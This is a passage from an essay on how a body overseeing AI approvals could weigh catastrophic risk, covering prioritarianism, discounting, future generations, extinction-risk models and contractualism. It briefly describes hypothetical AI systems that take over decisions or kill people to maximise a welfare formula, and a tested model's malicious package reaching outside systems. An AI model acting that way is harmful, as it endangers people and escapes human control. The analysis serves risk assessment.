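Analysts can also adopt this preference without meaning to. In *Efficiency and equity of community-based falls prevention pathways*, Kwon, Squires and Young (2025) ran their model of English falls-prevention services 800 times for each strategy, to allow for uncertainty in its inputs, and reported average EDEs at values of ε that included 11. This is harmless when the runs differ mainly in how many falls the services prevent. If an analyst used the same method to assess an AI model and a few runs ended in mass death, averaging would give those deaths less weight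 than the same number spread evenly over all the runs.

### Ex ante and ex post prioritarianism

Fleurbaey's method has two main rivals among people who want to give priority to the worse off. Both use a function g that rises more and more slowly as a person's lifetime well-being w increases, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with less. With Atkinson's weights, g(w) = w^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or the logarithm of w when ε is 1. Writing E for a probability-weighted average and Σ for a sum over people, the two versions are

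ex ante: Σ g(E[wᵢ])

ex post: E[Σ g(wᵢ)].

Ex ante prioritarianism averages how well each person might fare, then gives priority to those with poor prospects. Ex post prioritarianism gives priority to those who fare badly in each outcome, then averages across outcomes.

Adler and Treich use a small example to show that ex ante and ex post assessments can rank policies differently. Under the first policy, two people end up with 20 and 80 units of well-being if a coin lands heads, and with 60 and 40 if it lands tails. Under the second, they end up with 10 and 90 if it lands heads, and with 80 and 20 if it lands tails. The total is always 100, and the first policy gives the more equal result whichever way the coin lands, so it is better ex post. But the two people's expected well-being is 40 and 60 under the first policy and 45 and 55 under the second, so the second is better ex ante.

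Adler thinks this kind of case refutes the ex ante version. An adviser who knew how the coin would land, and who shared the body's concern for the worse off, would recommend the first policy either way. The body knows this before the coin lands, so it has no good reason to choose the second. Fleurbaey makes a similar point about climate change. Suppose cold countries gain and hot ones suffer in one scenario, the reverse happens in another, and the final distribution is much worse than today's in both. If nobody's expected well-being falls, an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless while knowing that the outcome will be bad.

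The ex post version has its own drawback, since it can override a preference that everyone shares. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, imagines two people with the same moderate illness. One medicine will completely cure one of them and do nothing for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one cured. A second medicine will give both a partial recovery. If both patients prefer the first, an ex post prioritarian who insists on the second overrides them both. Adler accepts this because the patients agree only as long as neither knows who will lose. That reply works when someone is certain to lose, but it is less convincing when everyone will win or lose together.

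The table applies the three methods to two people, each of whom either lives to 70 or dies at 30, with ε = 2. Every option has one expected early death, and scores are in years.

| Option | Each person's risk | Ex ante | Ex post | Average EDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known person dies early | 100% and 0% | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| They draw lots | 50% each | 50 | 42 | 42 |
| Independent risks | 50% each | 50 | 42 | 46 |
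| Both die early or neither does | 50% each | 50 | 42 | 50 |

Drawing lots raises only the ex ante scores. More importantly for catastrophic risk, no score in the table falls when the deaths happen together. The ex ante and ex post scores depend only on each person's own chances, so correlation between deaths does not affect them, and the average EDE rises as that correlation increases. An oversight body that uses any of these methods is therefore not averse to catastrophes, however high it sets ε.

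An analyst can build in such an aversion by adding up g(w) for everyone in each outcome and then applying a second function that makes each further fall in the total count for more than the last. Adler and Treich discuss this option and note that a policy's value may then depend on people it does not affect. Adler finds the same fault in Fleurbaey's method.

### A tenth of a year against a small chance of disaster

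Suppose that everyone in a population will live exactly 70 years. A new AI system would improve medical care and add 0.1 year to each life, but it carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster in which everyone dies at 30. Each person's expected lifespan with the system is

0.999 × 70.1 + 0.001 × 30 = 70.06 years.

That is more than 70, and everyone has the same prospects. There is no worse-off group to protect, so the system passes the ex ante test at any value of ε.

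The ex post result depends on ε. At ε = 2, the gamble is as good as living 70.006 years for certain, so the system just passes. At ε = 3, it is as good as living 69.94 years for certain, so the system fails. The result changes from pass to fail at an ε of about 2.1.

The choice of method matters even more at the values that surveys produce. An ex ante prioritarian would tolerate any chance of this disaster below about 1 in 400, while an ex post prioritarian with an ε of 10.95 would tolerate only about 1 in 325,000. The second figure is a large extrapolation from the evidence, because the English respondents never considered a risk of dying at 30. An oversight body that used their ε for an approval decision would be relying on that extrapolation.

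The ex post refusal depends on how much a life of 30 years counts compared with one of 70, not on caution about catastrophes. The result would be the same if each person faced a separate 1-in-1,000 risk, so that about 1,000 people in a population of a million died early. More strangely, an analyst who averaged EDEs at ε = 3 would refuse the system if the early deaths were scattered but approve it if everyone died together.

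Part of the disagreement is about how to measure well-being. The ex ante calculation measures it in years of life, so it assumes that a person would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 40 years to gain a tenth of a year. Many people might refuse. If so, the analyst should use a measure that reflects these people's caution, and the system could then fail the ex ante test as well.

### What people choose in experiments

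Surveys mostly do not show that the public dreads catastrophes and wants regulators to give them extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies in which people chose between policies that put other people's lives at risk. Of the 19 results they list, 13 point towards accepting the more catastrophic option, three towards avoiding it, and three are mixed.

Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% said yes, while 67% thought the separate accidents would be worse. In a study by Slovic and colleagues, more than 70% of several hundred students said they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person than the frequency of accidents that kill 300.

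Some of these answers may have more to do with fairness than with the size of an accident. Keller and Sarin described 100 islanders threatened by a fatal disease, with a limited supply of serum. A public health officer could give everyone a small dose, leaving each with a 10% risk of death, or give 50 northerners a double dose, leaving them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. Both plans have ten expected deaths. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, and their views on which plan was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly. Equal doses are technically the more catastrophic plan, but hardly anyone would notice the difference, since the variance in the number of deaths is 9 instead of 8.75.

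People have given contradictory answers to Keeney's dilemma. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton and colleagues (1982) asked whether a group of 100 should accept the certain death of one unidentified member or an independent 1-in-100 risk of death for each member. Of 118 people, 100 preferred the certain death, which avoids any chance of several deaths. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 chose the independent risks.

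Wording alone can change which option most people choose. Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered a choice between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. 72% chose the certain programme when the results were described as lives saved, but 22% did when the same results were described as deaths. When Druckman later stated both the deaths and the lives saved, 43% chose the certain programme.

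People's aversion to catastrophes also seems to depend on the type of danger. Itaoka and colleagues found this aversion when they asked about nuclear accidents with thousands of deaths, and a survey of 22 senior French officials found it too. Rheinberger found the opposite for road accidents. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that dread and a lack of personal control explain some of the difference. An AI-assisted epidemic resembles a nuclear accident more than a car crash in both respects, so the road studies may be a poor guide to how people would judge it.

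The comparison depends heavily on the choice of study. Rheinberger modelled the badness of d deaths in one accident as d raised to a power, and estimated the power at 0.84 from choices about road accidents. Applied to the biology model at the start of this section, that power makes the 1-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths only about a sixth as bad as ten certain deaths. A power of 1.1 would make it about three times as bad. Rheinberger's result is not a sound basis for judging a million deaths, because it comes from accidents with only a handful, and most of the other experiments also involved fewer than 1,000.

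Rheinberger's participants said that planners should answer for repeated small accidents, but they saw rare large ones as random. That view is a further reason for caution because it would often be wrong for an AI catastrophe, which investigators might trace to one approval decision by a handful of people.

### What a catastrophe destroys besides lives

The American president and vice-president do not fly together, because a crash could kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling advised a family of four who must fly, and who know that one of four planes is defective, to take the same plane. Each of them has a one-in-four chance of dying either way. On separate planes, one of them will die and the other three will grieve, while on the same plane there is a three-in-four chance that they all survive and a one-in-four chance that they all die, with none of them left to grieve. Rheinberger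 and Treich use both cases to show that whether people should share a risk of death or face it separately depends on the setting.

The two cases differ in what else the deaths destroy, which suggests counting those further losses directly instead of looking for a general attitude to large numbers of deaths. Ten scattered deaths in a city of a million leave its hospitals, courts and power stations with almost all their staff. An epidemic that killed half the city could leave too few staff to run them, and some people who survived the infection would die because they needed insulin, clean water or a surgeon. An estimate of expected deaths from the infection alone would miss these losses.

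When harms are scattered, the early ones also give warning of later ones. Doctors might trace the first three or four deaths to the medical assistant, and the oversight body could withdraw it before it caused the rest. An epidemic as large as the biology model's would leave little time to learn from early victims. The two systems have equal expected deaths only if nobody responds to the early deaths, so the assistant's true figure is probably lower.

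Compensation fails in a catastrophe. When a fraud or a wrong diagnosis harms one person in a thousand, the other 999 can compensate that person through insurance or taxes. If a disaster ruins everyone at once, nobody is left unharmed to pay. A developer's promise to cover the damage is also worthless if the developer, its insurers and the courts no longer exist.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion by comparing three risks with 200 expected deaths each: 200 certain deaths, an even chance of 400, and a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million. Sunstein would give priority to the last, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times worse for society than losing 200 people. Rheinberger and Treich report that Sunstein worries this risk may get the lowest priority in practice.

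None of this requires a separate penalty for large numbers. If an analyst has already estimated the deaths from collapsed hospitals and the harm from losing institutions, raising the death toll to a power above one would count those harms twice. Where those estimates are too uncertain to use, an explicit multiplier is a reasonable substitute, and some safety regulators set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Suppose the biology model is expected to cause ten deaths, and its benefits are worth as much as saving 15 lives in the same population. Approval stops being worthwhile once a death in the epidemic counts for more than 1.5 deaths elsewhere. The loss of a city that neighbours could help to rebuild might not justify a multiplier that high, but an epidemic that killed everyone in the world surely would, even before counting the people who would otherwise have been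 born.

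## Counting people who do not yet exist

An epidemic that killed everyone alive would also prevent every later birth. Whether that makes it worse depends on two questions that people often treat as one. One is how much a harm should count if it happens in 2126 instead of today. The other is whether it harms anybody when a person who could have lived is never born. Someone can give a death in 2126 full weight and still think an empty planet is no loss, provided nobody suffered as it became empty.

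### Discounting later harms

Most governments apply a discount rate, which reduces the value of future costs and benefits by a percentage for each year of delay. At 3.5%, a death a century from now counts as 1 ÷ 1.035¹⁰⁰, or 0.032, of a death today, so about 31 deaths then weigh as much as one now. At 1.5%, the number is about 4.4. The White House's regulatory office tells American agencies to use both 3% and 7%, according to Shulman and Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* At 7%, nearly 870 deaths a century from now weigh as much as one today.

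HM Treasury's Green Book has long used a standard discount rate of 3.5%, the sum of three allowances. Two percentage points are for growth, because people will probably be richer later and an extra pound will mean less to them. Another point covers the chance that some upheaval wipes out a policy's benefits before they arrive. The last half point is for pure time preference, valuing something less only because it comes later.

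The allowance for growth makes little sense for health. A richer person gets less out of an extra £100, but an extra year of life is worth no less to them. The Treasury therefore drops the two points when it discounts health and lives, which leaves 1.5%. NICE normally applies 3.5% to both costs and health. It allows 1.5% only in narrow cases, mainly for treatments that restore many years of near full health to people who would otherwise die or be severely ill.

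Using a lower discount rate for health than for costs can make it seem best to delay every programme forever. If costs shrink by 3.5% for each year of delay and health benefits by only 1.5%, every programme offers more health per pound next year than this year, so an analyst who looked only at that ratio would never start one. If the analyst subtracts costs from benefits instead, any programme whose health benefits are worth more than about 2.3 times its costs should start now.

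Nobody knows how fast economies will grow over a century, and this uncertainty is a reason to use a lower discount rate for distant effects. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 6%. The average rate is 3.5%, but the average weight on a death in 100 years is 0.19, rather than the 0.032 that a constant 3.5% rate would give, because nearly all of the average weight comes from the 1% case. The Treasury's standard rate falls in steps after 30 years, which raises the weight on a death in 100 years from 0.032 to about 0.05.

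An allowance for upheaval of one percentage point a year implies a 63% chance that something will destroy a policy's benefits within a century. An analyst who has already estimated the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe should replace this allowance with the explicit estimates, or they may count the same danger twice. Leaving it in also means that the more dangerous the future looks, the less weight the analysis gives to making it safe. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) examines this effect and distinguishes the risk of extinction from each person's own risk of dying, which people can partly offset by having children.

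Pure time preference is the hardest part of discounting to defend, because a child who dies in 2126 loses as much as a child who dies today. On its own, a rate of 0.5% a year would make a death a century from now count as 0.61 of a death today. A person may reasonably prefer a holiday this year to one next year, but that is a choice within one life.

### Is it a loss if nobody is born?

On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it. Extinction is then a loss of every good life that would have followed, and those lives could far outnumber the eight billion it cuts short. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war.

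Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which only 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

On the total view, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and even many supporters of the total view dislike it. Maximising average well-being avoids it but creates other problems. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider what an all-powerful AI would do with each formula. It would aim for as many people as possible if it maximised the total, but would keep numbers low, by anything from birth control to killing, if it maximised the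 average.

Person-affecting views hold that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. In *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, tlevin (2022) argues against the presentist version, which counts only harm to people alive now. For a presentist, extinction is terrible because billions of living people die early. If everyone instead lived a full life and chose to have no children, a presentist would see no harm.

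Presentism also has trouble with much more ordinary cases. If a company buries chemical waste in containers that will leak in 120 years, it harms almost nobody now alive, yet few people would excuse it. The obvious fix is to count everyone who will exist whatever the company does, but that group includes fewer people than one might expect.

If a couple conceives a month later, they have a different child. A widely used AI system changes where people work, whom they meet and when they start families, so after a few generations nearly everyone alive would not have existed without it. Suppose the system leaves the world of 2126 more dangerous, though life there is still worth living. Its inhabitants can't say that approving the system made them worse off, because they would never have been born if it had been refused. This is the non-identity problem, also due to Parfit.

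One common answer is to compare positions instead of individuals. For example, whoever is born in 2126 after the approval fares worse than whoever would have been born then after a refusal. An oversight body can use this rule for pollution, debt or a more dangerous world. The rule does not help with extinction, because then nobody would be born to fill the position.

Contractualists ask whether each affected person could reasonably object to a decision, and they compare objections individually instead of adding them up. A person who never exists cannot object, so on a strict reading extinction is wrong because of what it does to the people it kills. A contractualist who allows possible people a claim must still ask how strong each claim is.

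### How much risk would faster growth justify?

Economists have tried to work out how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. (Jones made up the 1% to show how the trade-off works.) Another year of use is worth the danger as long as

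δ × v(c) < g,

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, v is about 6, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer, v rises. With these figures, society should keep using the AI until v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Jones calls it γ, and it is the same quantity as the ε in the income weights. If γ is 1, v reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich as today. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If γ is 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. If the yearly danger doubles to 2%,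 the expected loss in the first year is 2% × 6 = 12%, more than the 10% gain, so nobody should switch the AI on.

A second version of the model has a single risk at the start. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting when the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
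| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth little extra risk, because utility has a ceiling and a comfortable American is already fairly near it. Poorer people are further from it and have more reason to accept risk. The evidence on γ doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. The American government uses 1.4 for income weights, which gives a limit of about 12% in Jones's formula for 10% growth. The range Acland cites, 1.2 to 2.0, gives limits from 20% down to 5%.

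Growiec and Prettner find far stricter limits on acceptable risk. In their model, an AI that can do all human work takes over the important decisions. It either serves people perfectly, with growth of perhaps 30% a year, or kills everyone. If γ is 1 and the discount rate is 3%, their representative person accepts up to a 45% risk of immediate extinction, but if γ is 2, she accepts only about 1 in 87,000. If the danger grew with consumption, she would prefer never to develop the technology.

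Most of the gap between Jones's 4.9% and Growiec and Prettner's 1 in 87,000 comes from how they value life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the level below which a person dies, and their results imply that people start at about 47,000 times that level. When γ is 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Jones uses 6 years, based on standard American estimates. Putting 6 into Growiec and Prettner's equations raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction to about 8%. They report that the heads of several AI companies have put the risk at roughly 10% to 25%, so the representative person in their model would still refuse, but by a much narrower margin.

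### Longer lives

The last column of Jones's table assumes that AI also leads to medicine that halves the yearly death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk at γ = 2 then rises from 4.9% to 29%. It rises because the model puts a ceiling on the utility of extra consumption but not on the utility of extra years of life. Each further year is worth as much as the last, so a planner can trade these years directly against those lost to extinction.

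In Jones's model, caring more about the distant future makes an analyst more cautious only if AI leaves lifespans unchanged. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. In a simple example Jones gives, the same number of people are born each year but each lives twice as long, so twice as many people are alive at any time. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept a 50% chance of extinction to bring that about.

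This result assumes that the choice is between taking the risk now and never having the medicine. A society that expected to last for thousands of years would lose little by waiting 50 years for a safer way to get the same treatments. Jones acknowledges that delay may be the best policy while safety research can still reduce the risk.

### Paying to reduce the risk

An oversight body may not need to settle how to count future people to justify spending on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) leaves them out of its main calculation. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's national output per head. In the paper's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full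 year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

Jones also tried ten million combinations of assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the cases, because the danger was small or money did little to reduce it. The assumptions about how much money helps are the weak point, since nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar of research removes. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raised the main estimate from 15.8% to 29.5%, so the case for spending is considerably stronger when future people count but does not depend on including them.

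Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument using the American government's own methods. They describe a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion, including up to $10 billion for AI. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of nine billion, that reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points and saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% for ten years.

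About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if nobody else counts. But the 0.1-point figure is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. If the true figure were below about 0.077 points, the benefit to living Americans would not cover the cost at these conservative values.

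In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley advise people who care about the far future to campaign for catastrophe policy based on standard cost-benefit analysis, instead of asking governments to treat the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. They argue that voters would reject the sacrifices this would require, and that most of the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test. They would fund the rest, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, only as far as citizens are willing to pay. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

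Present and future generations both benefit from vaccines and safety research, so their interests align there. Their interests align less reliably when reducing a risk means withholding something that living people want. Shulman and Thornley concede that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures for their diseases, and a decision about whether to approve an AI system can force a choice between such benefits and lower risk.

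### Waiting for a safer launch

In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom counts only living people and treats their deaths during a delay as the main drawback of waiting. In the simplest version of his timing model, people die at a rate of 2.5% a year before the launch and hardly at all after a successful one. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of preventing that death, so waiting also lowers their chance of survival by two points. These effects nearly cancel, and Bostrom finds that the best delay is about eight months. He finds it best to launch at once if the initial risk is 5%, and to wait more than nine years if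 it is 50%.

Those answers change drastically if only humanity's survival matters, as someone might think if they expect future people to vastly outnumber the living. With the same 20% risk and rate of safety progress, and a 0.1% chance each year that other dangers end humanity, the best delay rises from eight months to 29 years. At Bostrom's death rate, about half of the people alive at the start would die before the delay ended.

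Binder (2021) argued in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble even for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks.

Discounting can also reverse Bostrom's advice. With a 50% risk that research cannot reduce, he recommends launching at once if a year of life counts equally whenever it comes, and never launching if its value falls by 3% for each year further in the future. Centuries of extra life are then worth much less, while the danger is immediate. But if life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, he again recommends launching at once.

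Bostrom thinks a pause is most useful after a system exists but before its full release, because researchers can then test the system itself. In most of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts from a few months to a few years. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less careful countries or turning into a permanent ban, and says that the models alone don't support any particular policy.

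In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations and ignores what living people want, including whether they consent. Many of them care about what happens after they die. Bostrom replied in an online discussion that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. He defended the analysis as one voice in a "moral parliament", where several ethical views share influence. This is a fair defence of studying the question, but the jump from eight months to 29 years supports the critics. Leaving out future people changes the answer more than many of the inputs Bostrom varies, so an oversight body should decide whether to count them before adopting his delays.

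### The old and the young

Old and young people's interests conflict over when to launch as well as whether to, because many old or sick people would not live to see a later, safer launch. The sick and the poor also have less to lose if a launch fails, so Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier date.

This depends on who counts as worse off. If the measure is years of life remaining, the old are worse off. If it is total lifespan, which is closer to the health weights used in England, Bostrom suggests that people of around 80 in rich countries are worst off, because the young can expect decades of medical progress. But some people think that a life is roughly complete at 70. On that view, the young have the stronger claim and much more to lose, and the best delay is significantly longer. Bostrom rejects this idea because much of what makes extra years unattractive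 in old age is illness and loneliness, which the new medicine might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

Priority for the worse off can also favour delay if the analyst applies it ex post. Suppose a population of 30-year-olds would otherwise live to 70, and a launch would either give them another 1,400 years or kill them immediately. If only expected years matter, a 97% chance of death is acceptable. An ex post prioritarian with ε at 2 would accept no more than 42%. With ε at 10.95, the value from the English survey, the limit is about 1 in 4,600, though this again applies the survey result far beyond the questions respondents were asked.

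The people who decide whether to approve AI systems are rarely very old or dying. Bostrom points out that if decision-makers always come from groups with good reason to wait, each new cohort may postpone the launch again.

### Enormous numbers and tiny claims

If future people count in full, their interests can outweigh every other consideration. Haggstrom quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The arithmetic works if humanity's future contains 10¹⁶ people, since 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ is 100 million expected lives. An oversight body that took this literally would refuse a cure for cancer if the cure raised the chance of extinction by the same amount. It would also have to approve a system that killed a million people if the system reduced the risk of extinction from asteroids by that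 much.

Discounting at 1.5% a year shrinks the total, so a population of constant size that lasts forever counts as about 67 years' worth of people. This solves the problem by giving people in the far future almost no weight, but the case for doing that was weak to begin with.

A better reply is that the future may not be so long. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, as Growiec and Prettner report. If every century were that dangerous, humanity would last another 550 years on average. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, some 70 billion more people would be born, around 140,000 times fewer than 10¹⁶. Cutting today's risk by one percentage point would then save about 700 million future lives in expectation, compared with 80 million living ones. Future lives would still make up most of the total, but cutting the risk by a millionth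 of a percentage point would save only about 700 of them in expectation. The reply fails if humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards.

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, rejects adding up many people's small claims to outweigh one person's much stronger claim. Most people would stop a train to save a man on the track, however many passengers were late for work as a result. No passenger has a complaint nearly as strong as his, and nobody suffers the sum of their delays. Curran argues that attempts to reduce catastrophic risk typically give each future person an extremely weak claim too, whether one judges ex ante or ex post. The argument depends only on how uncertain the benefit to each person is, and does not discount future lives. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral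 Views*, also uses doubts about adding up small claims to challenge the priority of the far future.

The strength of this objection depends on the size of the risk. If a refusal lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, a future person who would live for 80 years gains 42 minutes in expectation. That claim is much weaker than the claim of a patient who loses ten years because of the refusal, and on Curran's approach it remains weaker however many future people share it. This calculation treats "someone born in 2126" as a single claimant, although any particular individual has almost no chance of being born, whatever the oversight body decides. If the refusal lowers the chance of extinction by five percentage points, the same future person gains four years, which is more than many living patients would lose.

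## Risks people choose and risks imposed on them

Curran's objection to adding up tiny claims was about future people, but it applies equally to the living. An approval can give millions of users a small benefit each and gravely harm a few people who never used the system. The methods described so far count a year of life the same whether a user or a third party loses it, so they ignore whether those few had any say.

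Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI coding assistant has 20 million users, and each gets a yearly benefit they value as much as an extra hour of life. Criminals also use it to break into hospital computers. The attacks kill ten patients a year, all from a population of 10 million people who never use the assistant, and each victim would have lived another 40 years. Each year the users gain the equivalent of 20 million hours of life, or about 2,280 years, and the victims lose 400 years, so a simple sum favours approval.

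An oversight body could reverse this decision by counting harm to third parties more than 5.7 times as much as the same harm to users. Alternatively, it could deny that an hour each for millions of people can outweigh a death.

A multiplier on third parties' risks needs a reason that the figures don't already include. Their row already shows their exposure and lack of benefit, so the only reason left is their lack of choice. Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that this matters in itself, because it makes a moral difference whether someone who gambles for a fortune stakes their own life or another person's.

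Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, and venting the gas means ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights. That objection mostly disappears if the repairman volunteers. If he doesn't, multiplying imposed risks to give them more weight can't settle the matter, because the neighbours haven't agreed to their risk either.

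In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) proposes that analysts first identify who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides, then look for troubling combinations of these roles. Anthropic made the decisions in its cybersecurity tests and stood to benefit from them, while the owners of the 15 systems that ran its model's malicious package were only exposed to the risk.

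### Objections one person at a time

Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998, is the best-known theory that limits adding up burdens across people. On this theory, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would allow it. People may object only on their own behalf, so a million people's small complaints don't add up to a large one. Nobody can reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

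The research organisation Rethink Priorities explains the theory with an example of Scanlon's. A technician named Jones is getting painful electric shocks in the room that transmits the World Cup final, and freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. If a billion people were watching, they would lose a combined 19,000 years or so of viewing time. Scanlon would free Jones because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

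Jones's shocks are certain, but when harm is only a risk, contractualists disagree about when to compare complaints. Ex ante contractualists, including Johann Frick, compare people's prospects before anyone knows who the victims will be. Each non-user of the coding assistant has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing 40 years, an expected loss of 21 minutes, while each user gains an hour. On this view, a user has a stronger complaint against refusal than a non-user has against approval, so the body should approve.

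Ex post contractualists compare how people will fare once the harm has happened. Somebody will almost certainly die, even though nobody can name the victims yet. Someone who loses 40 years has a far stronger complaint than someone who loses an hour, so on this view the body should refuse.

Frick's examples include mass vaccination. If a vaccine protects everyone who receives it but carries a tiny independent risk of grave harm, each person has reason to accept it, even though some people in a large programme will certainly be harmed. Rethink Priorities points out that ex post contractualists find such programmes hard to justify. The coding assistant is a harder case for ex ante contractualism because the people at risk are not the people who benefit.

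James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma in which ex post objections make most public policy hard to justify, while a fully ex ante test may recommend nothing different from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But the ex ante test and cost-benefit analysis can disagree. If the assistant's benefit fell to 15 minutes per user, users would still gain about 570 years in total, against 400 lost, so cost-benefit analysis would favour approval. An ex ante contractualist would refuse, because each non-user would stand to lose more than any user stood to gain.

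The ex ante answer also depends on what the body knows. Suppose investigators find that all the danger falls on 10,000 patients on life support in hospitals with outdated computers. The same ten deaths now mean a 1-in-1,000 risk for each of these patients, or an expected loss of about 15 days. A benefit of an hour per user no longer justifies approval, so a developer who wanted approval would have a reason not to investigate who is at risk.

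In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen objects that ex ante views treat irrelevant information about personal identity as morally important, and proposes counting both the harm that occurs and the risk people have to live under. In the hospital case, however, information about identity is useful on any theory, because the approving body could make approval conditional on protecting those patients.

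The ex ante version also has an uncomfortable implication in the gas leak case. The repairman's risk is 900 times any neighbour's, so the manager should vent the gas, even though this would lead to about nine extra deaths.

### Which benefits can outweigh a death

Someone can refuse to trade a life for any number of headaches and still think the number of people should matter when the harms are closer in severity. Voorhoeve (2014) defends a principle that allows this, Aggregate Relevant Claims, in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* An analyst first discards any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim on the other side, then adds up the rest. Saving a large number of people from being permanently bedridden can outweigh saving one life, but sparing any number of people a very minor harm can't.

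This is limited aggregation. If the body compares actual outcomes, an hour is presumably too little to count against 40 years. If it compares prospects, 21 minutes and an hour are similar enough for every claim to count, and the larger total wins. The verdicts on the coding assistant are therefore:

| Test | Each user gains an hour | Each user gains 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of gains and losses | Approve | Approve |
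| Ex ante contractualism | Approve | Refuse |
| Limited aggregation, ex ante | Approve | Approve |
| Ex post contractualism | Refuse | Refuse |
| Limited aggregation, ex post | Refuse | Refuse |

The two ex post tests can disagree when the benefits are larger. If the assistant also saved thousands of people from permanent disability, Voorhoeve's principle could permit approval, while a contractualist who never adds up claims would still refuse.

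Limited aggregation could also justify the American definitions of catastrophic risk in ignoring a day's illness, however many people suffer it.

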